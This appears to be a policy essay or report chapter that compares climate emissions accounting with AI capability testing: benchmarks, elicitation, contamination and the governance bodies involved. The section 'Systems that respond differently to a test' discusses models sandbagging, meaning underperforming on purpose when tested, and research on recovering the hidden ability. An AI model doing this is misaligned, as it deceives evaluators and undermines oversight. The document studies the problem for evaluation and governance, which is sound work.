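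An accounting method cannot correct false data, but it can include cross-checks. The Guidelines, for example, tell compilers to make a second estimate of carbon dioxide from fuel, based on the national fuel supply (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks). If the supply figures show that a country used 50 million tonnes of coal, but power stations, factories and households account for only 43 million, the compiler has to explain the other 7 million.

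This check is weak if the same office produces both sets of figures. In 2015 China published revised energy statistics showing that it had burned up to 17 per cent more coal in some years than previously reported, largely because earlier surveys had missed small companies. The method for calculating emissions from coal had not changed, and applying it perfectly to the old statistics would still have given the wrong figure.

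Independent evidence is the best protection against false data. Trading partners' customs records can expose a false import figure, satellites can detect large methane leaks, and inspectors can visit a factory. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can ask a government for more information and visit with its consent, but they have no right to enter a power station or a refrigerant factory to check what its owners reported.

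## How measuring AI capability differs from measuring emissions

A herd of cows gives off a definite amount of methane, and scientists can check a compiler's estimate by measuring methane in the air. Nobody can check an AI system's capability independently like this. Evaluators give the system tasks and see which ones it completes, so their choice of tasks and conditions affects the result.

The three tiers in the Guidelines are still a useful place to start, because AI evaluators also choose between cheap methods and expensive ones.

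### An AI version of the three tiers

The nearest thing to a tier 1 default is a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations that a developer's computers perform to train a system. Systems trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a regulator can use compute as a rough guide without running the system at all. As with cattle, the estimate is a multiplication. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second but averages 40 per cent of that speed:

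20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ calculations

Tier 2 would be a standard benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that is usually marked automatically. Evaluators need access to the system to run it, much as a country using tier 2 for emissions needs data on its own cows. Tier 3 would be a long evaluation by experts or a human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the AI system.

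The Guidelines' decision tree would carry over well to AI testing. A regulator could use training compute to choose the few systems to benchmark, and the benchmark scores to choose which of those to send for expert evaluation. A small administration would then spend its money where an error matters most, as it does with key categories in an emissions inventory.

### Grades that measure different things

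Every tier for cattle estimates methane in tonnes, so if a good tier 2 estimate for a herd is higher than the tier 1 estimate, the compiler can treat the difference as error in the tier 1 default. Depending on the method, AI results are a number of calculations, a percentage of tasks solved or a difference between two groups of people, and no formula converts one into another. When an expert evaluation and a benchmark disagree, both may be correct because they measure different abilities.

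Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks that its staff do regularly. None met the standard it expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, but when people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

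Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the grading in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of an earlier round. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and the score is the share that the model's work meets. They warn that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean a model is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier requirements. The earlier round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so a gap of 17 points is a rough figure. It is still much too large for a regulator to treat the two models as equal because their index scores match.

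A single index can also hide opposite results in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessors of the two models above. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The research firm SemiAnalysis produced a third ranking from 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Depending on the test, GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of its rivals, level with Fable 5.2 or well behind it.

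How a test is marked can matter as much as the tasks it contains. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source programs. A model is given a description of each fault and writes a fix, which passes if the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which four people who maintain such programs reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests. After allowing for inconsistency among the reviewers, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the passing fixes. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback. A treaty would have to specify whether a fix counts as a success when it passes the automatic tests or when a maintainer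 would accept it.

### How far elicitation moves the result

Even on a fixed set of tasks, the result depends on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation. A large part of that effort is the token budget, which limits how many tokens (fragments of words) the model may read and write.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI systems on cyberattack tasks and expresses the result as a time horizon. AISI defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a system has an 80 per cent chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares time horizons at two budgets. Lyptus Research made a similar comparison, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

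Other researchers changed different conditions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison of low and high elicitation for a 2024 model on SWE-bench Verified. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a test of small models on school mathematics in which only the answer length limit changed.

| Test | Less elicitation | More elicitation | What changed |
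|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon, one recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens |
| Cyber time horizon, best current models | 2 hours | 14 hours | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens |
| Cyber time horizon, GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours | 2 million to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% | Low to high elicitation effort |
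| School mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | 19.5% | 78% | Answers of up to 192 tokens to up to 768 |

Each model's training compute is the same in both columns, so a compute threshold would miss all of these differences. The differences are also large compared with the uncertainties in an emissions inventory. With a 40 per cent uncertainty in a methane factor, the true value may be 1.4 times the estimate, whereas AISI's larger budget multiplied the horizon by six or seven.

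Elicitation can even reverse a conclusion. In the mathematics test, researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training. When answers had to be short, its score rose from 1 to 14 per cent, so the training seemed to help. When longer answers were allowed, the model scored 24 per cent without the extra training and 14.5 per cent with it. Under the short limit, the test had mostly measured whether a model stops early.

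No single token budget suits every test, even a very large one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, they told the models whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points.

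| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
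| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

On the medical questions, giving the models more than 600 times the usual budget barely helped, but giving them extra attempts helped a great deal. An evaluator who raised only the budget would wrongly conclude that the models had reached their limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models were told whether their answers were right and 9.3 points when they were not. Whether an evaluator should give this feedback depends on what the test is for, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in worked, while a doctor with a difficult case usually has nobody to confirm the diagnosis.

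McFadyen and colleagues used one simple setup throughout and describe their results as a lower bound. Their FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems, and the gains on that benchmark varied greatly between models.

Constant errors in an emissions inventory cancel out of the trend, but elicitation errors in AI capability tests cancel less completely. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so tests with a fixed small budget understate newer models' capability by a growing margin. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

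Stronger elicitation can also look like progress in the models. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and has people judge whether a client would accept the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index was released and 15.8 per cent in a later round. The later round used newer models and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Without running the old models on the new scaffolding, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each. A country would have the same problem if it changed both its herd and its method of estimating the herd's emissions in the same year, and did not recalculate earlier years with the new method.

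Test results may differ more between evaluators than between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation moved results much more than changing the model version. For this reason, METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time improving the scaffolding for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

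### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark can become outdated in less than two years, while an emission factor for cattle goes out of date over decades, as cows grow larger. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had checked 1,699 problems and kept 500. It became a standard measure of progress in coding, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

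OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty marking and leaked answers. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for fixes that weren't in the description.

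That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If no system could solve those honestly, a perfect system would score about 84 per cent, three points above the best score at the time. The gap between the leading models' scores and 100 per cent therefore showed little about their ability. OpenAI chose the 138 problems it checked because a model had failed them, so the 59.4 per cent error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the benchmark's error rate would be 16 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

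Such faults are common. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported on Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart 2026). The reviewers verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on the other four.

A sound benchmark also becomes less useful once systems solve nearly all of it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, and describes such scores as the most these tests can measure. A perfect score can show that a system is above a threshold, but not how far above, and it cannot distinguish the system from a stronger successor.

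AISI has the same difficulty with its cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

An arrangement like the IPCC's would struggle most with how quickly AI benchmarks go out of date. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the benchmark was published. The IPCC's 2019 *Refinement* took longer than that to write, and its use is still optional. A benchmark written on that schedule could be useless before any government had to use it.

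### Tests that leak into training

Publishing an AI test can change the systems it is meant to measure, whereas the IPCC can publish its default values for cattle emissions, and the evidence for them, without changing how much cattle emit. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and if that text includes the test and its answers, a model may reproduce an answer without being able to work it out.

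To check whether models had seen the problems in SWE-bench Verified during training, OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Another model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning contained memorized information from a program's release notes about a feature that the hidden tests required.

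Leaks of benchmark material into training data raise scores and weak elicitation lowers them, but an evaluator can't assume that the two effects cancel. Leaks can happen without dishonesty, because the benchmark's programs and discussions of it are all over the internet, and a developer who wanted to keep them out of the training data would have to find every copy.

The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret, and OpenAI argues for more privately written tests with trained human graders. But outsiders can't check a secret test. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and publish examples, because the problems were public. IPCC authors have to hand over the data behind their default values, but a government whose company failed a secret test would have to trust the people who wrote it.

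Evaluators could publish the procedure (the kinds of task, the budget and the marking rules) and keep only the current questions secret. They could release old questions once they replace them, so that critics can examine the quality of past tests. This would restore some openness, but evaluators would have to keep writing new questions, and critics would find a test's faults only after its verdict had taken effect.

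### Systems that respond differently to a test

The owner of a refrigerant factory could run the destruction equipment properly on the day an inspector visits and neglect it afterwards. An AI model could itself respond differently when a request resembles a test, and its score might then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. In that case, a low score on a dangerous task could mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it did not use it.

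Researchers study one part of this problem by making models deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging, and then trying to recover the lost ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that alters a small set of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text the model draws on. Adding this method to prompting techniques maintained or improved the scores those techniques recovered. Its results were also more consistent than those from retraining the whole model, which varied widely between runs when there were only a few training examples.

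This result is encouraging, but the researchers had an easier problem than evaluators would. They had caused the underperformance and knew what the unmodified model could do, so they could measure how much ability they had recovered. An evaluator testing a new system does not know its full ability, so they cannot tell whether a failed search means there is no hidden ability. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer may refuse to give a foreign inspector.

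### Results that are risky to publish

Openness also allowed a university to compile the American emissions inventory when the government stopped. Countries may keep individual figures confidential, but the national total remains public.

Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities often have the most reason to withhold their most important results. A full record of a successful test attack shows how to carry it out. Even a score alone may help someone choose which system to steal or misuse, and how much computing power to buy for it.

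Evaluators can publish how often an AI system's attacks succeed without revealing how they work. AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation in 3 of 10. Another government can compare these counts with its own, but it can't check them without access to the same system and simulations, which few governments would have. Under the climate treaties, anyone can read a country's emissions report and look for misapplied methods. Only a small group of people with clearance could check a secret AI evaluation, and they would probably come from the countries that already have the strongest AI industries.

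### A yes or no from an uncertain number

An emissions inventory is useful even if it is off by 40 per cent, since it still shows which sources are large and whether they are shrinking. But a capability threshold needs a definite answer, because it determines whether the developer may release the system.

The invented rule forbids the release of any system able to break into at least half of a set of protected networks. Suppose the test uses 20 networks and results on different networks are independent. A system with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 24 per cent chance of breaking into ten or more, in which case the rule would wrongly forbid its release. A system with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of breaking into nine or fewer, in which case its developer could legally release it. With 200 networks, the chance of either error falls below 1 per cent.

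Building 200 realistic networks would be slow and expensive. AISI's cyber tasks include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and these matter most for judging the strongest systems. A larger test also reduces only random error. If evaluators allow too few tokens, a test with 200 networks will still underestimate what a system can do.

Kyoto also used uncertain estimates to decide whether countries had complied, so uncertainty alone does not rule out a threshold. But Kyoto set each country's limit as a percentage of its own 1990 emissions, so an error that skewed every year's estimate by the same proportion did not change the verdict. A capability threshold such as "half of the networks" has no base year, so a similar error could change the verdict.

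The parties could try to imitate Kyoto by comparing each new system with an older reference system under identical conditions. Part of the error would cancel, but AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so a test with a small budget would underestimate the newer system more than the reference. The newer system would then appear closer to the reference, and so safer, than it really was.

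Kyoto's safety margins, which were always set to the country's disadvantage, may be easier to adopt. AI evaluators could forbid release at a score well below the level that worries them. But because horizons grow sixfold or sevenfold at a larger budget, the margin would have to be very wide and would also block many harmless systems.

### Problems the two fields share

The climate arrangement offers more guidance on difficulties that the two fields share. Both depend on self-reporting. Governments compile their own emissions inventories, and AI developers run most of the tests on their own systems and publish the scores at launch. Outside evaluators generally need the developer's cooperation, as reviewers under the Paris Agreement need a country's consent to visit. AISI, for example, could test Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access.

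AI capability testing and emissions accounting both rely on expert judgement where measurements are lacking. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. IPCC authors were also short of measurements for coal exploration. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that safety testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses also rate its risks subjectively.

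METR measured how far such judgements vary. It gave its reviewers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who had written each one. The reviewers accepted 68 per cent. METR then divided the models' results by this figure, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34 per cent of the time scored 50 per cent. Where people grade a system's work, a treaty could require them to grade some work of known quality as well, so that other governments would learn how strict the graders were.

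Countries' unequal capacity to take measurements is at least as serious a problem for AI as for emissions. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues ran 100 tasks five times each, with up to 30 million tokens per run. That allows up to 15 billion tokens for one model on one benchmark under one of the two feedback conditions, though most runs stopped earlier. AISI, part of a rich government, notes that the most informative evaluations may be expensive and is trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs. A ministry with two or three people could not do this work, just as it could not study thousands of cattle.

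Another reason for a shared default is comparability. AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what the best models can do, but it has kept that limit in its time-horizon estimates so that it can compare models released at different times. The Guidelines' regional defaults involve the same trade-off. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators test models at matched budgets over a wide range and publish the whole curve. A treaty could adopt this as a default budget that every evaluator must use, with larger budgets for systems close to a threshold.

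AISI found that on its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a system needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Evaluators could therefore set the default token budget by task length instead of using one limit for everything. However, AISI has tested this relationship in only two fields, results vary widely, and newer systems may need fewer tokens.

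Recalculation also has a close counterpart in AI testing. When Epoch AI improved its scaffolding and raised its token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the benchmark a new version number, retested the most important models and left the old results out of its main chart. Inventory compilers do much the same when they change a method and recalculate earlier years. But a compiler can recalculate 1990 emissions from old statistics, whereas an evaluator needs the old model in working order and has to pay to run it again.

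## Who could write and adopt AI test methods

An AI test method would need experts to write it, a body to confirm that it is sound, and a meeting of governments to make it binding. At the end of 2026, various AI bodies do parts of this work, but none was set up to provide methods for a treaty.

| Role | Climate arrangement | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | Inventory task force and its authors | A network of ten government AI institutes; the ISO/IEC committee on AI | China is outside the network; no agreed method for testing dangerous abilities |
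| Judging whether it is sound | The Panel | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel | A mandate to assess methods |
| Making it binding | COP, CMP and CMA | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance; G7 | A treaty, and the power to decide |
| Checking the results | Expert review teams | Government institutes that test models | A right of access to the models |

### The network of AI institutes

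The nearest counterpart to the inventory task force began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, published by the American standards agency NIST, announced its joint mission statement. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

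The new name describes a technical body much like the task force, but the network has ten members, while the IPCC has 195. China, home to several leading AI developers, is not a member. Most of the network's authors are officials of its member governments, whereas most IPCC authors are outside experts chosen by a bureau. A government that disliked a draft test method could therefore instruct its own staff to oppose it.

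### What the joint exercises found

The network has run three joint exercises to learn how institutes can test the same model and get the same answer. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores on two public benchmarks:

| Institute | School mathematics, first result (%) | School mathematics, after correction (%) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
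|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes had set different limits on answer length and used different programs to extract the final answer from the model's text. The institutes found this by exchanging code and reading each other's logs, and Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after correction. Reviewers can find a misapplied inventory method in a similar way if they can see the calculations.

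The reading scores differed because the American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. None of the institutes had made a mistake, but if a treaty had set a threshold of 80 on this benchmark, the model would have crossed it in the American test and not in the British or Singaporean ones. Exchanging code cannot settle such a difference, because the parties first have to agree on how much elicitation the test requires.

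The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated grading gave fairly similar results across languages, but that human reviewers found errors in the grading, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also wanted more detailed marking criteria, because even people working in the same language could interpret an answer differently. This time the institutes agreed on instructions for the cybersecurity tests before starting, which saved time afterwards.

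In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. One group gave agents about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, in nine languages, and used two other models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely. The two models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. A treaty that relied on automated judges would need people to check a sample of their verdicts.

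In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the full report, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one model passed tasks involving sensitive information 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse in Farsi at following the malicious instructions hidden in its tasks, rather than safer. It expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A pass on such a test can therefore mean either good behaviour or low ability, and only low ability would count under a capability threshold.

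Another group, Seah and colleagues, ran cyberattack tasks on two openly released models and found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. AISI later found that recent models gain a great deal from much larger budgets, so if the network had made 2.5 million a fixed default, it would already be misleading. Seah and colleagues instead recommend trying several limits on a comparable model first, then choosing one beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. They also found that the models had run into faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so those failures may partly reflect the evaluators' own software.

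### The network's first guidance

In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, completed its first common guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It draws on NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 and AISI's elicitation protocol.

Its most concrete instruction is to divide a benchmark's questions into three parts before starting. Evaluators use a handful to see how the model behaves, 70 to 80 per cent to improve their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which they have not looked at, for the final score. Without this unseen set, they might tune the prompts to particular questions and report a score that the model could not repeat on new ones.

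This protection makes the result less precise. From a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 for exploration, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If the model answers half of the 50 correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points either way. With all 200 questions, it would be about 7 points. A test meant for a legal threshold would therefore need far more questions than the final score requires.

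The guidance also tells evaluators to mark answers the same way for every model, but lets them vary the prompts between models if they want to measure the most each can do. This division is sensible for a treaty too, because evaluators can standardise marking without understating what any model can do.

The network postponed much of the work a treaty would need. Its guidance covers only existing benchmarks that a computer can mark. It excludes agents, expert assessments, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and human-uplift studies. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so evaluators get no help deciding when a score is high enough to matter. And it contains no equivalent of a tier 1 method. IPCC authors have to supply default values for every source they cover, but the network specifies no default benchmark, token budget or pass mark, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions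 of a test are good practice.

As a partial answer for evaluators with little money, the French institute suggests that they identify the decision a test will inform, start with light testing, and go deeper only if they find a signal, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This approach is close to the Guidelines' decision tree. The network's next guidance will focus on agents.

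No member has to follow any of this. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents the guidance as help for organisations that assess models. Members are also still building their own tests. In July, NIST opened a platform that grades models on data nobody else has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August, the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

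### Standards committees

The other groups that could write the test methods are committees of ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, was set up in 2017. Its members are national standards organisations, including those of China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement an AI treaty would most need.

It can also approve a text without unanimity. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In the IPCC's Panel, a few governments can hold up a decision for years.

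The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. This requirement doesn't specify editions, so a new standard can gain some legal weight without a decision by a treaty body. But governments can depart from it for reasons of national security, and many see dangerous AI capabilities as a national security issue.

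SC 42 has mostly written about subjects other than capability tests. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, and a company could meet it without measuring what its models can do. A standard usually takes about three years, so a committee that started writing a test of cyberattack ability now would finish around the end of 2029. Readers normally have to buy the standards, while the IPCC's Guidelines are free.

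### Who assesses the science

Two bodies review research on AI for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them.

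The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the founding resolution, the panel produces a yearly summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

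Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel has a mandate to write test methods. Both summarise existing research, as the IPCC's assessment reports do. They could still help a treaty by judging whether a method written elsewhere measures what it is meant to measure. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report already discusses how poorly pre-release tests predict a model's effects in use. But a favourable judgement from either would not count as acceptance in the IPCC's sense, because governments do not endorse the Safety Report in a plenary or sit on the UN panel. The UN panel's remit also excludes military uses, and an AI system that can break into protected networks is of obvious military interest.

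### Who could make a method binding

The General Assembly resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all governments, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It has the wide membership that the AI network lacks, but each session ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than binding decisions. To adopt a method as the CMA does, governments would first need a treaty giving some meeting that power.

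The G7 group of rich democracies has gone further on content but with far fewer countries. Its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow it. Companies describe their testing in their own words, so a reader cannot compare one firm's results with another's. Emissions reports would also be hard to compare if countries did not use a common method for their inventories.

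European institutions have come closest to the climate model. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty on AI that provides for a conference of the parties. The committee that negotiated the treaty later adopted a separate method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. Governments may use or adapt this method but don't have to. The method covers rights rather than capabilities, though, and parties need not apply the treaty to their national security activities.

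The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law, is closer to capability testing. It requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes. The code thus sets a quality standard for tests but leaves the choice of test largely to the developer.

Private groups have drafted AI treaties that would create technical bodies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and a new technical body would monitor large groups of chips and review the limits.

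The hypothetical developer with 20,000 chips used about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly 70 times this limit, and would reach the limit in about a day and a half. The institute chose a quantity that inspectors can check by finding the chips, so the treaty would not depend on a contested test. In the Guidelines' terms, the treaty would rely entirely on tier 1. Like any compute threshold, the limit would miss the effect of elicitation, which is partly why the draft also restricts research into more efficient methods.

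*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, also starts with limits on computing power set by an international commission, and it treats a reliable science of measuring intelligence as something still to be developed. Neither draft would give its technical body a finished capability test to run.

### Arguments over an IPCC for AI

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. After the United States resisted, the plan became a looser body in 2020, the Global Partnership on AI, which later merged its work with the OECD's.

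Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, two technology executives, revived the idea in the *Financial Times* in October 2023. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed an independent body of experts to tell them what the systems could do and what was likely to come next. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body argued for a global panel on grounds of fairness, because most countries have few AI experts of their own and depend on what others choose to tell them. The UN panel is largely the result of that recommendation.

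The most common objection is speed. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues warned that a process like the IPCC's would struggle to keep up with AI. They proposed two tracks, a broad one under the UN and a narrower, more independent one on the risks of advanced systems. The Safety Report supports their view, since it has come out every year. This is possible partly because governments comment on the text but do not approve it line by line, which also makes it easier for a government to disown the findings.

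Companies also hold much of the knowledge needed to write AI test methods. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who called for an IPCC-like body for digital technology in *Nature* in 2023, saw firms' control of data as a reason to create one, because researchers working alone have little leverage. But that control is a serious obstacle to writing methods. IPCC authors may use only research that is public by a cutoff date, and the strongest AI models are often unreleased when their developers first measure them. A body that kept this rule for AI would write about the previous generation of models, but without the rule, outsiders could not check its evidence.

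Governments with leading AI companies raise the hardest objection, that capability is a matter of national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt himself co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, treats advanced AI as a problem of deterrence between rival powers, much like nuclear weapons. Shared measurement is still possible, since nuclear rivals have agreed on inspections, but these positions make it unlikely that governments would give test results to a panel that includes their rivals.

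Sharing information on AI is much easier to arrange between two allies than among 195 governments. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to share information on AI capabilities and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The next month, ten governments signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Six of them belong to the AI network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

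Even an ally's institute can lose access to models, because AISI has no legal power to obtain them and relies on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports that in September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Until AISI regained access 17 days later, one government could stop the network's coordinator from measuring the most important systems.

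### Findings shared with one government

Flaws found in widely used cryptography show how AI companies and a government can handle a dangerous test result. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had advised an immediate move to newer encryption.

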